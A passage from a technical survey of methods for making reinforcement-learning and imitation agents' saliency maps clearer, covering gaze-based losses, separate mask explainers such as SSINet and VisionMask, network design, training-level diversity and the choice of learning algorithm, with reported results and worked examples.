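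Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, had people mark the irrelevant parts of the input to a classifier and penalised the gradients there. For one image, the loss is

L = L_class + λ·Σᵢ (Aᵢ · ∂/∂xᵢ Σₖ log ŷₖ)²

where Aᵢ is 1 if pixel i is marked as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, and ŷₖ is the predicted probability of class k. They also considered enlarging the gradients on relevant pixels. They decided against it because a confident network should often have small gradients even there, and nobody knows in advance how large the gradients should be.

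They tested the loss on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. In the training images, the shade of the square indicated the digit, and in the test images it was random. An ordinary network classified 99.6% of the training images correctly but only 55% of the test images. With the squares marked as irrelevant, the same network was about 96% accurate, as it was on digits without squares. In a simpler task with two equally good rules, marking 50 images (0.2% of the data) was enough to make the network switch rules, provided every training batch included marked images.

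Choosing λ is difficult because a validation set often contains the same misleading clue as the training set. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the two parts of the loss are about equal, and found that being off by a factor of ten made little difference. Reward has the same weakness as a guide to choosing λ for agents, because an agent that exploits a misleading clue can score just as well during training.

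The formula would also need changes for use on a policy. With two actions of probability p and 1 − p, the derivative inside the square is

(1/p − 1/(1 − p))·∂p/∂xᵢ

The bracket is −8.9 at p = 0.9 but zero at p = 0.5, where the penalty vanishes however strongly a marked pixel affects the decision. Policies usually begin training with nearly equal action probabilities, so the penalty would have little effect while the agent is learning its first behaviors.

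### Turning gaze into a loss

An eye tracker can record gaze while a person plays, so nobody has to mark the frames by hand. *GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) turns these recordings into a target map g for each frame. It draws a bell-shaped spot at each gaze point and adds up the spots from the current frame and its neighbours. In Atari games, a point from j frames away counts 0.7ʲ as much as a current one. Earlier points stand for things the player still remembers. Later points help because the eyes often move to an object just before it becomes important, and they can be used only because the recording is complete before training starts.

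The network's own map p comes from its last convolutional layer. Banayeeanzade and colleagues average the absolute activations over the layer's channels, apply a softmax and enlarge the result to the size of the image. They then minimise

L = L_BC + λ·(1/M)·Σᵢ (pᵢ − gᵢ)²

where L_BC is the imitation loss and M is the number of pixels. The target has a peak of 1, but the softmax weights have to sum to 1 over the whole grid, so this loss favours maps that are more concentrated than the gaze. For three cells with targets of 1, 0.8 and 0.2, the best possible map is 0.6, 0.4 and 0.

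Saran, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze*, proposed a coverage-based gaze loss, which penalises a network for having low activations where the person looked:

C = Σᵢ gᵢ ln(gᵢ/pᵢ)

This is the KL divergence between gaze and map, with both summing to 1. Gong, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *AutoFocus-IL*, instead penalise features outside the marked regions:

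C = ‖(1 − g)⊙ψ²‖

where ψ stands for the features of the last convolutional layer.

Suppose a Breakout player looks only at the ball. The table compares the three penalties for a network with activations on the ball, the paddle or both. For the first two penalties, the map is the activations divided by their sum.

| Activation on ball | Activation on paddle | Coverage loss | Squared error (sum) | Features outside the gaze |
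|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 36 | 2 | 0.04 |

The coverage loss increases most when the network misses the ball. It would be infinite in the last row without the small constant that Saran and colleagues add to the formula. Gong and colleagues' penalty does not change when the ball disappears from the map, so only the imitation loss makes the network attend to the ball. A network can also reduce this penalty without changing its decisions by dividing all its features by ten and multiplying the next layer's weights by ten.

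All three penalties discourage attention to the paddle, although a Breakout agent needs to know where it is. Saran and colleagues intended to avoid this. They write that their loss does not penalise activations where the person did not look, because those regions may also contain useful information. However, the map comes from a softmax, so the loss still depends on the total weight in those regions, though not on how that weight is distributed among them. The derivative of the loss with respect to the score of cell k is pₖ − gₖ. If half the map's weight lies on the paddle and none of the gaze does, training pushes the paddle's score down with a strength of 0.5.

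The policy can still use the paddle, because the map only summarizes the layer and the later layers receive all its channels. This protects the agent's skill, but it also lets the map match human gaze while the decision depends on something else.

### Results in imitation learning

Saran and colleagues tested their loss on 20 Atari games with gaze records from Atari-HEAD. With 15 minutes of play per game, it raised the scores of behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation, by 95% on average, with improvements in 19 games. They also added it to T-REX, which learns a reward function from recordings ranked by quality and then trains an agent on that reward with PPO. Scores rose by 390% (standard error 204 percentage points), with improvements in 15 games. The gaze term in T-REX acts only on the reward network and is not used to train the final policy, so this result does not show that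 a gaze loss works on the policy itself.

Average percentage gains can be misleading when some scores start near zero. In an earlier test by Zhang and colleagues, feeding predicted gaze into an imitation network raised its Breakout score from 1.3 to 16.1, a gain of 1,138%, but the agent still played badly.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues found much smaller gains when they trained agents with the coverage loss on their own recordings of 1,160 minutes of play from 15 games. Behaviour cloning had scored poorly on Atari-HEAD, possibly because the players were not good enough, so they made new recordings. They trained eight networks per game and method, and tested each network with 100 random seeds. They also created a second version of each game, in which the screen shows the player's previous action. Players often repeat an action, so a network can predict the next one from this indicator without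 learning to play, a problem called causal confusion. The table gives the mean gain over behaviour cloning.

| Method | Ordinary games | Games with the indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage loss | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| Predicting gaze and action together (GRIL) | 5.2% | 12.8% |
| Hiding random objects, without gaze (OREO) | 13.0% | 11.3% |
| Dropping features far from the gaze (GMD) | 9.6% | 17.9% |
| GABRIL | 13.0% | 27.1% |
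| GABRIL with GMD | 22.7% | 32.7% |

OREO uses no human gaze data, but it does as well as GABRIL in ordinary games. It hides whole objects at random during training so that the network doesn't come to depend on any single object. Gaze has a clear advantage only when the screen contains a misleading indicator. The two methods also seem to work in different ways, since combining them gained 21.9% in ordinary games and 29.3% in games with the indicator.

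The gaze loss reduces causal confusion but doesn't remove it. Averaged over the 15 games, adding the indicator lowers behaviour cloning's score by 30% and GABRIL's by 22%. In a similar test, Saran and colleagues found drops of 48% without their loss and 34% with it.

In two games, GABRIL still performed reasonably well with only 20% of the gaze records. In the driving simulator CARLA, it outperformed behaviour cloning by 8.2% on routes from the training data and by 8.5% on new routes. Banayeeanzade and colleagues note that it is not designed to prevent confusion over time, where a network copies the expert's recent actions because they usually continue.

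There is much less evidence about the maps than about scores. Banayeeanzade and colleagues show two moments from a left turn, in which GABRIL's map marks a cyclist, the oncoming cars and the road ahead, while the map from behaviour cloning is hard to interpret. GABRIL's loss trains its map directly, so the map is expected to resemble gaze. Saran and colleagues also drew perturbation maps, which their loss does not train directly. In a Breakout example, the T-REX reward network marked the ball only after training with gaze. In a Ms. Pac-Man example, the network still failed to mark both of the places the player looked at.

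### Letting another model draw the target

Eye tracking requires special equipment, and a robot's camera rarely shows what its operator sees. Gong and colleagues therefore replace the person with a vision-language model, a network that takes images and text and answers in text. Their method builds the target map as follows:

1. The model receives 25 frames from a recording. It summarises the task and lists the objects that could appear.
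2. An object detector finds these objects in every frame, and a tracking algorithm follows them from frame to frame.
3. The recording is split wherever an object enters or leaves the scene. For the first frame of each part, the model sees the expert's action and selects the objects that matter for it. It might keep a pedestrian on the road, for example, and discard one on the pavement.
4. Each selected object becomes a bell-shaped spot on the target map. Spots from the previous four frames remain, but they are fainter and wider.

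Gong and colleagues trained driving agents on the CARLA recordings from Banayeeanzade and colleagues, with λ = 10. The driving score combines safety, efficiency and success on a scale from 0 to 100. On routes from the training data, behaviour cloning scored 47.8 and AutoFocus-IL scored 62.4. On new routes, they scored 12.2 and 30.2. AutoFocus-IL also beat the best method that used human gaze by slightly more than 2.2 points on training routes and 1.7 on new ones. These leads are smaller than AutoFocus-IL's standard errors of 3.9 and 2.8, so the results are stronger evidence that automatic maps can replace human gaze than that they are superior to it.

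Much of the improvement depends on the spots from previous frames. Without them, the score on known routes was 49.8, barely above behaviour cloning. They probably help partly by keeping an object on the target map when the detector briefly misses it.

They also trained a real robot arm on two tasks, each with and without distracting objects in the background. The table shows the number of successes in ten attempts.

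| Task | Behaviour cloning | AutoFocus-IL |
|---|---|---|
| Lift a carrot | 5 | 7 |
| Lift a carrot, with distractors | 1 | 7 |
| Pull a pot | 2 | 8 |
| Pull a pot, with distractors | 0 | 6 |

With only ten attempts, the difference between 5 and 7 successes could be due to chance, but the other differences are large. As with gaze, the benefit is greatest when the scene contains something misleading. Both experiments measure the agent's success, not its saliency maps, so they do not show whether the trained networks attend to the selected objects.

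The target also includes the model's mistakes. The model rates importance only at the start of each part of a recording, so if a pedestrian later steps from the pavement onto the crossing, the target map may still leave them out. The loss would then discourage the network from attending to someone the agent must avoid.

*Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Pani and Yang, 2026) applies a gaze loss to a much larger kind of network, a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and produces a robot's movements. The model divides each image into patches, for example 256, and Pani and Yang add λ times the KL divergence between gaze and the model's attention over these patches to the training loss. The gaze targets come from a network that predicts where people look in first-person videos, and no person's gaze was recorded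 for the robot data.

On LIBERO-Spatial, a set of simulated tasks that test whether a robot understands where objects are, the success rate rose from 85.9% to 95.5%. Gains of 6 to 8% had already appeared after 20,000 training steps. This is also imitation learning, since the model learns from recorded movements. In one example, the ordinary model's attention is scattered over the scene, while the gaze-trained model attends to the plate it has to pick up.

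That attention map shows how the instruction relates to the image, but not how the image affects the movement. In Pani and Yang's design, the part of the network that produces movements can attend directly to every image patch, so the instruction's attention could be on the plate while the movement depends partly on something else in the scene.

### Marked regions in reinforcement learning

In *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Guan, Verma and colleagues (2020) tested the use of human marks in training agents that learn from reward. Their method, EXPAND, trains a deep Q-network. Every few episodes, a person watches a recording of the agent's play, labels actions as good or bad, and marks the objects that matter with boxes. An object detector suggests the boxes, so the person mostly removes irrelevant ones. EXPAND then makes several copies of each marked frame,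 blurs everything outside the boxes, and uses the copies in two ways.

The first is to train the network on the person's labels with both the original and the blurred frames. If the person calls an action good, the loss is the gap between its Q-value and the highest Q-value. If the person calls it bad and it is the agent's preferred action, the loss pushes its Q-value below that of the next-best action by a fixed margin. The second is a penalty on any difference that the blurring makes:

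C = (1/n)·Σᵢ (1/|A|)·Σₐ |Q(s, a) − Q(s̃ᵢ, a)|

where s̃ᵢ is one of n blurred copies and |A| is the number of actions. The weight is λ = 0.1. This closely resembles SGQN's consistency loss, except that the mask comes from a person. Guan and colleagues chose blurring over black patches because a black patch can have a meaning of its own. In their taxi game, for example, the destination is a black square.

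They compared EXPAND with an agent that received only the good and bad labels, using a program instead of a person to give every agent consistent feedback. In the taxi game and Pong, EXPAND reached a nearly optimal policy with 35% fewer samples. It also did better in Asterix and the racing game Enduro, but only matched the other agent in the first room of Montezuma's Revenge. With real people and 30 minutes of training in Enduro, it again learned significantly better. People gave an average of 2,026 labels when they also marked objects and 2,405 when they didn't, so the marking took little extra time.

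In the same experiments, Guan and colleagues also tested matching a map directly to human marks. They gave the Q-network the attention module from *Free-Lunch Saliency* and penalised the squared difference between the module's map and the marked boxes. The agent failed to learn a usable policy in any of the five games. They suggest that matching the marks conflicted with earning reward, and that deep reinforcement learning may be too unstable for such a loss.

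This is one implementation with one type of network, so it does not rule out gaze losses for agents that learn from reward. But it is reason for serious caution, because the same kind of loss helps in imitation learning. An imitating network's targets are the expert's actions, which are fixed, while a Q-network's targets depend on its own changing estimates, and an extra loss can disturb them. EXPAND requires only that irrelevant regions do not change the Q-values, rather than prescribing a map. Its results measure learning speed, not how clear its maps are.

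### Whether human gaze is a good target

If agents come to look where people look as they get better at a task, a gaze loss might just speed up that change. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, tested whether the change happens in PPO agents on six Atari games. They drew perturbation maps at different stages of training and compared them with the output of a network trained to predict human gaze. The average correlation between the two rose from 0.170 before training to 0.320 afterwards. This similarity was itself correlated with the agents' scores, at 0.813.

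None of these agents was trained on gaze data, so the task must have made their maps more human-like. Guo and colleagues ruled out two simpler explanations by also comparing the maps with on-screen movement and with visually striking features. Similarity to movement was much less closely related to the score, and similarity to striking features fell as scores rose.

But the correlation with score does not show that training an agent to copy human gaze would improve its play. Score and similarity to human gaze both rise during training, and better play may produce more human-like maps rather than the reverse. The final agreement between agents and people is also modest, with a correlation of 0.320, compared with 0.924 between agents trained with different random seeds. Trained agents therefore consistently attend to things that people do not look at.

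Some of these differences may be necessary. Gaze is good evidence that a place matters, but a lack of gaze is weak evidence that it doesn't. A person can glance at the number of lives and remember it, while a network given only four frames has to get the number from the screen each time. People also notice things at the edge of their vision without looking at them, which Gong and colleagues give as a reason why gaze losses need careful tuning.

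Guo and colleagues varied the discount factor, which sets how much an agent values later rewards. In Breakout, agents with a factor of 0.9 attended mainly to the ball, as people do, while agents with a factor of 0.9999 attended to the number of lives. In Seaquest, when an enemy was close, agents with the usual factor of 0.99 were distracted by the oxygen bar. Those with a factor of 0.9 attended to the enemy and scored 15% higher. More human-like attention went with better play here, but the change in attention came from valuing immediate rewards more, without a gaze loss.

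They conclude that a good loss should encourage agents to attend to the places people look at, without penalising attention elsewhere. Such a loss would avoid the problem with the paddle, but it would not make maps clearer. If the attention weights do not have to sum to 1, a map that marks the whole screen covers every gaze point and incurs no penalty. To make maps clearer, the loss has to discourage attention to regions people don't look at, and those regions may contain information the agent needs.

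### Hiding disagreement between agent and person

Comparing an agent's saliency map with human gaze also helps find the agent's faults. Guo and colleagues collected 100 frames per game from just before an agent lost a life. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agents' maps were less human-like on these frames than usual. In one example, the agent did not attend to an enemy that a person would have watched. In Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, the maps were more human-like than usual. One Ms. Pac-Man agent attended to the ghost and still ran into it. These two faults need different remedies because the first is in the agent's attention and the second is in its choice of action.

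A gaze loss weakens this test. If training makes the map match human gaze on every frame, the map marks the enemy whether or not the agent takes it into account. A gaze loss would also weaken the test for the agents that Greydanus and colleagues trained with hint pixels. People would not look at the hints, so the loss would train the network to keep them dark on its map. If the policy still used the hints through weak activations, the map would not show it.

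GABRIL's results suggest that this risk is real. Its loss discourages activations on the indicator of the previous action, but adding the indicator still lowers its scores by 22%, so the agents probably still depend on it to some extent. Someone who looked only at a perfectly human-looking map would miss this dependence. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) point out in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that saliency alone cannot establish whether a policy uses a feature, and they combine their maps with tests of behaviour.

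If the loss actually stops the agent from using the hints, a dark map is correct. A different kind of map can help to show whether this has happened or the loss has only hidden the disagreement. In the Ms. Pac-Man example from Saran and colleagues, a perturbation map showed that the reward network still missed one of the two places where the player had looked, even after training with gaze.

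## Getting clearer maps without changing the policy's loss

A gaze loss, like every other loss term meant to make maps clearer, changes the agent that the map is meant to explain. If a self-driving car hits a cyclist, investigators need to know what its network responded to at that moment. They cannot learn this from a map of a retrained network, because it describes a different network.

Zuo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, add that retraining an agent just to explain it is very expensive and may make it play worse. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, hope that interpreting networks won't require training them differently. If it does, they want the drawbacks to be small, so that developers have no reason to avoid interpretable networks.

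A better mapping method can remove clutter that the old method added, or leave out weak influences, but it can't remove clutter that comes from the agent's sensitivity to the background. Changing the network's design or its training data could make the agent less sensitive to the background, but either change also produces a new agent.

### A separate explainer for a frozen agent

Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Discovering of Interpretable Features for Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network called SSINet to draw maps for an agent whose weights stay fixed. It works as follows:

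1. The frozen agent processes a frame s and gives its output π(s).
2. A decoder turns features of the frame into a mask m with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Its design follows U-Net, a network for outlining objects, which enlarges coarse features step by step and adds finer features from earlier layers. This helps the mask follow the edges of objects.
3. Multiplying the frame by the mask darkens every pixel with a low value, and the frozen agent processes the result.
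4. Training adjusts the decoder so that the agent's two outputs match and the mask stays small.

In outline, the loss is

L_mask = E[D(π(s⊙m), π(s)) + λ‖m‖₁]

where D measures the difference between the two outputs and ‖m‖₁, the L1 term, is the sum of the mask's values. A mask of ones makes D zero but has the largest possible L1 term, and a mask of zeros does the opposite.

SSINet uses a custom loss function to get clearer maps, as Nikulin and colleagues had suggested, but the loss trains the explainer instead of the policy. SGQN also compares full and masked frames, but it uses the comparison to change the agent. SSINet can't lower the agent's reward because it never changes the agent, though its map may be wrong.

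Shi and colleagues tested SSINet on Atari games and in Duckietown, a driving simulator. To see whether the masks kept what the agent needed, they let it drive using only masked images. On nine of ten Duckietown maps, it earned higher returns than with full images, although they show this only in a graph and give no numbers. The masks seem to have kept enough to drive well and removed some things that distracted the agent. But unless the higher returns were due to chance, the agent must sometimes have acted differently with masked images, so the masks do not describe exactly how it drives with full ones.

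They also scored the masks with two measures. The feature overlapping rate is the share of the relevant features that the mask keeps, and the background elimination rate is the share of the background that it removes. If the relevant objects cover 200 pixels of an 84 × 84 frame, and a mask keeps 180 of them along with 500 background pixels, the overlapping rate is 90% and the elimination rate is 93%. The two rates must be read together, because a mask that keeps everything scores 100% on the first and a mask that keeps nothing scores 100% on the second. Both also require labels for which pixels are relevant. If people supply those labels, the rates measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

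### VisionMask

The explainer of Zuo and colleagues, called VisionMask, also tests the pixels outside the mask. It has the structure of DeepLabV3, another network for outlining objects, and draws one mask for each of the K possible actions. Let a be the action that the agent chose and m the mask for it. VisionMask makes two images from the frame, with r as a constant filler value:

s₁ = s⊙m + r·(1 − m) and s₂ = s⊙(1 − m) + r·m

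The image s₁ shows what the mask marks, and s₂ shows everything else. The frozen agent turns them into action probabilities p and p̃. The loss has four main terms, each of the last three with its own penalty weight, and a standard penalty on large network weights:

- The imitation term, −(1/K)·ln p(a), is low when the marked pixels alone lead to the chosen action.
- The entropy term, (1/K)·Σₖ p̃(k) ln p̃(k), is lowest when the other pixels leave the agent completely undecided.
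- The average term is the mean value of the mask, which keeps it small.
- The smoothness term is the mean difference between neighbouring pixels, which discourages speckle.

The last two also apply to the masks for the other actions, which are combined by taking the highest value at each pixel. The smoothness term affects whether the marked pixels form connected regions, which neither entropy nor an L1 term measures.

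Because this approach leaves the policy's loss unchanged, Zuo and colleagues could test VisionMask on PPO agents that other people had trained and published. They masked each frame with the map for the chosen action and checked whether the agent still chose the same action. The table gives the share of frames on which it did, along with an F1 score calculated from precision and recall averaged over the actions, so that rare actions count as much as common ones.

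| Game | Same action: VisionMask | Same action: RISE | Same action: SARFA | F1: VisionMask | F1: RISE | F1: SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Mario Bros. | 90.8% | 80.5% | 16.9% | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Enduro | 90.6% | 90.3% | 27.9% | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.14 |
| Seaquest | 95.3% | 92.0% | 44.8% | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 97.7% | 92.6% | 42.4% | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.31 |

The F1 scores separate VisionMask from RISE more clearly, probably because masked images that always trigger the most common action can still match the agent's action on most frames. The comparison favours VisionMask because its imitation term trains it to do what these scores measure, while the other methods have no such training.

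SARFA's low scores may be weak evidence about its maps. The maps may have had low values nearly everywhere, so that multiplying the image by them replaced most of it with filler. This seems more likely than Zuo and colleagues' suggestion that the maps, like those of Greydanus and colleagues, mark almost every pixel, because an image with almost every pixel kept would look like the original and should usually lead to the same action.

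Insertion and deletion tests give a more balanced comparison. VisionMask had the best insertion score in all four games, with a wide lead in Ms. Pac-Man (0.63, against 0.46 for RISE) and a narrow one in Enduro (0.40 against 0.39). But SARFA had better (lower) deletion scores in Enduro (0.33 against 0.35) and, when Zuo and colleagues deleted the whole image, in Ms. Pac-Man (0.19 against 0.20). These results contradict their statement that VisionMask beat every other method in every game.

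In selected examples, removing what VisionMask marked changed the agent's action. In Super Mario Bros., the agent moved left, and VisionMask marked two carnivorous plants ahead of it. When the plants were replaced with filler, the agent jumped to the right. In Seaquest, the agent stopped firing once the marked shark was removed.

### What a fitted mask leaves out

A mask like SSINet's shows pixels that are enough to produce the action, and the agent may use others as well. Suppose an agent jumps if it sees a pit (x₁ = 1) or a warning sign (x₂ = 1), and a bird overhead (x₃ = 1) makes it more hesitant:

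P(jump) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), with z = 4·max(x₁, x₂) − 2x₃

On a frame with all three objects, z = 2 and the agent jumps with a probability of 0.88. Setting hidden pixels to zero gives these results:

| Pixels in the mask | P(jump) from these pixels | P(jump) from the other pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Pit | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Pit and bird | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Pit and sign | 0.98 | 0.12 |
| All three | 0.88 | 0.50 |

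If D in SSINet's loss is the squared difference in P(jump) and each marked pixel adds λ, marking the pit and the bird reproduces the agent's output exactly and gives a loss of 2λ. Marking only the pit gives 0.010 + λ, which is lower whenever λ is above 0.010. The best mask never contains both the pit and the sign, because either can replace the other. Someone who sees only the pit marked would not expect the agent to jump at a sign with no pit behind it.

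VisionMask's entropy term can correct this. If the mask contains only the pit, the sign and the bird still lead the agent to jump, so the pixels outside the mask contain useful information. Those pixels leave the agent undecided only when the mask contains all three objects. With an entropy weight of 1, and ignoring smoothness and the other action's mask, marking all three objects gives the lowest loss as long as the average term's weight is below about 0.16. Above that, marking only the pit or only the sign gives a lower loss. The researcher's choice of weight can therefore determine whether the same agent gets a complete or an incomplete map.

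Hilton and colleagues found that a real agent had several ways of detecting the same object. Their agent plays CoinRun, a platform game with buzzsaws, enemies and a coin to collect. They found a feature inside the network that responded to buzzsaws, and edited the weights so that later layers could no longer use it. Collisions with buzzsaws then ended 12.76% of levels instead of 0.37%, while failures from other causes hardly changed, which confirms that the feature mattered. But when they made the buzzsaws invisible to the unedited agent, collisions ended 32.20% of levels. The edited agent must therefore still have been detecting many buzzsaws in ways that the feature did not show.

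Masked images can also differ greatly from anything the agent saw in training. No game shows a frame that is mostly flat filler, so the agent's reaction to one may be a poor guide to how it normally plays. As with SGQN, blacking out a black object changes nothing, so the L1 term removes the object from the map. Shi and colleagues had to recolour black objects in the Atari game Tennis for this reason. Zuo and colleagues found their agents sensitive to both black and blurred filler, so they used a different constant value for each game instead.

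The explainer could exploit these unusual images. Training sends gradients through the frozen agent, much as an adversarial attack does, and rewards any mask that triggers the right action. The mask might do this through its own outline or through patches of intermediate brightness, without showing the objects the agent relies on in normal play. The smoothness and average terms make this harder, but a check on the same kind of masked images would not detect it. A better check is to make an object invisible in the game, as Hilton and colleagues did with the buzzsaws, because the rest of the scene stays normal.

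Agents trained with SGQN have less of this problem because their training includes masked frames, which is an advantage of changing the policy's loss. Hilton and colleagues also warn more generally against explanations that depend on a second model, because that model may badly distort the information. A separate explainer leaves the agent unchanged, but users then have to check the explainer too.

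### Changing the network's design

The way a network summarises its features can also affect its maps. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Implicit Spatial Representation in Visuomotor Policy Learning*, compared four ways of passing image features to a robot's policy. Average pooling and max pooling reduce each feature map to its mean or highest value, which discards its position. Another version passes on all the values. Spatial softmax pooling passes on only the position of each feature. It turns the activations Fᵢ into weights and calculates an average position:

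pᵢ = exp(Fᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(Fⱼ/τ), x̄ = Σᵢ pᵢxᵢ

Here xᵢ is the horizontal position of cell i, from −1 to 1, and the temperature τ sets how strongly the highest activation dominates. The vertical position is computed the same way.

A row of three cells at −1, 0 and 1 shows why this might lead to cleaner maps. With τ = 1 and activations of 0, 0 and 3, the average position is 0.86, close to the active cell. If the background activations rise to 1, it drops to 0.68. If the first cell also has an activation of 3, the average is 0, where there is no object. Background activity therefore gives the policy a false position, so reducing it can lower the ordinary training loss. Chen and colleagues do not test this explanation, but it fits their results.

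The policies learned three short tasks with a simulated robot arm by imitation. Spatial softmax gave the cleanest and most localised highlights in the saliency maps, mostly on the objects and the gripper, while the other versions gave more diffuse or less consistent ones. This comparison was made by eye from example frames, and the paper reports no measure of sharpness or faithfulness.

The evidence about performance is stronger. Averaged over the three tasks and three kinds of policy, the success rate was 90.0% with spatial softmax, 81.1% with average pooling, 71.9% with max pooling and 70.7% without pooling. Spatial softmax passed on only 64 numbers, compared with 4,608 without pooling.

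The order reversed on a harder task, hanging up a tool precisely. Spatial softmax succeeded in 4.7% of attempts and the version without pooling in 8.7%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the network shrinking each 84 × 84 image to a 3 × 3 grid before pooling, which leaves too little detail to locate a tool exactly. Taking positions from several layers raised the rate to 11.3%. Their full design, PRISM, combines these positions with an attention layer. It averaged 13.4% across two kinds of policy, against 5.0% for ordinary spatial softmax, and its saliency maps also looked cleaner. On two simple tasks with a real robot, PRISM and the ordinary version did equally well.

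For these robots, a design with clearer maps could also perform better, whereas in Atari, Dense FLS had crisper maps but mostly lower scores. The robot result may not carry over to agents that learn from reward. Averaging a feature's position could also cause problems in games with many identical objects. If one feature responds to every enemy in Space Invaders, its average position is somewhere in the middle of the group.

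Hilton and colleagues also redesigned their network to make it easier to interpret. They removed connections that let information skip layers, and replaced max pooling with a smoother version to make the gradients more continuous. Using 5 convolutional layers instead of 12 seemed to help most, because it concentrated the features that identify objects in a single layer. They aimed to avoid a noticeable loss of performance, but they do not report a direct comparison with the original network.

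### More varied training levels

CoinRun generates a new layout for every level, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a few routes. Hilton and colleagues came to think that this variety was the main reason they could interpret their agent. Their diversity hypothesis is that interpretable features tend to arise if, and only if, the training data are varied enough at the same level of abstraction. With too little variety, the network can memorise details and has no reason to learn general features, which usually become the best way to succeed once the data are varied enough.

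Their maps trace the value estimate V back to a hidden layer instead of to the pixels. With A(x) as the layer's activations and F as the part of the network after it, the map is

A(x) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αA(x)) dα

This method, called integrated gradients, averages the gradient as the activations rise from zero to their actual values. For example, let F(A) = min(1, 2A) and A = 1. The ordinary gradient is zero because F has already reached its maximum, but the integrated gradient is 1, the activation's full contribution. The values in a map add up to V(x) − F(0). A positive value means that the activation raised the agent's estimate of its future reward, and a negative value means that it lowered the estimate. Hilton and colleagues then group the layer's channels into a few features, such as one for coins and one for buzzsaws, and give each a colour.

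To test the hypothesis, they trained agents on seven different numbers of levels, with two agents for each number. Two researchers independently rated eight features of each agent on whether the feature consistently marked the same objects and whether its effect on the value made sense. The table gives the average and range of the four ratings, and the share of unseen levels the agents completed.

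| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged interpretable | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 84% | 70–96% |

Every agent completed more than 99% of its training levels, so the difference does not show in the training score. In a separate analysis of an agent trained on only 100 levels, the features focused on irrelevant background objects. Its value estimate rose smoothly, which suggests that the agent had memorised how long each level takes.

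The ratings are subjective and noisy. For one of the agents trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The researchers did not see how many levels each agent was trained on, but could partly guess it from the smoothness of the value estimate. They also stopped rating once the trend seemed clear, which could bias the result. Hilton and colleagues call the results mainly illustrative and the hypothesis "highly unproven".

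Some of their other results don't fit it neatly. They added visual variety by generating new images for the game's objects and adding noise, but when they tried to create images that would strongly activate individual features, they still got only shapeless clouds of colour. They suggest that variety may matter only if the task requires the network to deal with it, and CoinRun can be solved with simple visual shortcuts.

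The experiment also measures whether features have a consistent meaning, which is different from sharpness. In one CoinRun frame, ten combinations of position and channel accounted for more than 80% of the map's total. The values were so concentrated that Hilton and colleagues blurred them over neighbouring positions, which made the map slightly less sharp but made the strength of the values easier to see.

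Ordinary Atari games offer much less variety than CoinRun, so the hypothesis predicts that agents trained on them will learn features that are hard to interpret. More varied levels could help without adding a clarity term to the loss, but someone would have to create them.

### The learning algorithm and the task

Beylier and colleagues measured how the choice of algorithm affects what an agent attends to. Switching algorithms changes the ordinary loss but doesn't require a clarity term. They trained ten agents with each of four algorithms on four Atari games, all with the same network design. They then added up the saliency on each type of object and tracked its share during training.

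In Breakout, all the agents first shifted their attention from the bricks and the on-screen score to the ball and the paddle, before their play improved noticeably. DQN and QR-DQN, which estimate Q-values, ended with about 60% of their attention on the bricks, while PPO and the related A2C ended with about 20%. QR-DQN, PPO and A2C all scored about 400 points, so performance did not explain the difference in attention. Beylier and colleagues trace part of that difference to DQN and QR-DQN learning from stored past frames.

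Changing the colour of the bricks removed almost all of DQN's and QR-DQN's reward but hardly affected PPO and A2C. Recolouring the wall and the score display made little difference to any of the agents. The agents that attended most to the bricks, according to the maps, were therefore also the ones that depended on the bricks' appearance, which supports the maps. The differences between algorithms also appeared with three other saliency methods.

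These results show that the algorithm can change what a map marks, but they don't show which algorithm gives the clearest maps. The measure counts how much saliency falls on each object, so the score is the same whether that saliency is spread evenly over the object or concentrated on a single point within it. The algorithms also differed in their settings, such as the number of stored frames, so the loss alone may not explain the differences between their maps.

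Beylier and colleagues also varied the task. A simulated human arm had to press one of four buttons, and agents trained with fixed buttons relied mostly on the felt position of the arm. When the buttons moved during training, the agents attended to them significantly more. However, the task became much harder, and the average score was −4.5, compared with 76.4 with fixed buttons.

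## What a clarity term costs in reward

Researchers disagree about whether an agent has to give up reward for a clearer map. Nikulin and colleagues wrote in 2019 that built-in interpretability often lowers reward considerably, so developers usually have to choose between interpretability and top scores. Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, were more hopeful about networks that learn from labelled examples. They argued that training can end at many settings of the weights that predict about equally well, so a penalty might lead it to one that people can understand, with no loss of accuracy. SGQN's consistency loss even raised reward, nearly doubling the score on unfamiliar backgrounds. A short calculation shows when to expect a clearer map to lower reward, leave it unchanged or raise it.

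### Free, costly or profitable

Suppose a single number x describes how an agent divides its attention. Let R(x) be its average reward and C(x) the clarity term, so that training looks for the x with the highest R(x) − λC(x). Near the setting x* that is best for reward, a smooth reward curve looks like the top of a parabola, while C has some slope c:

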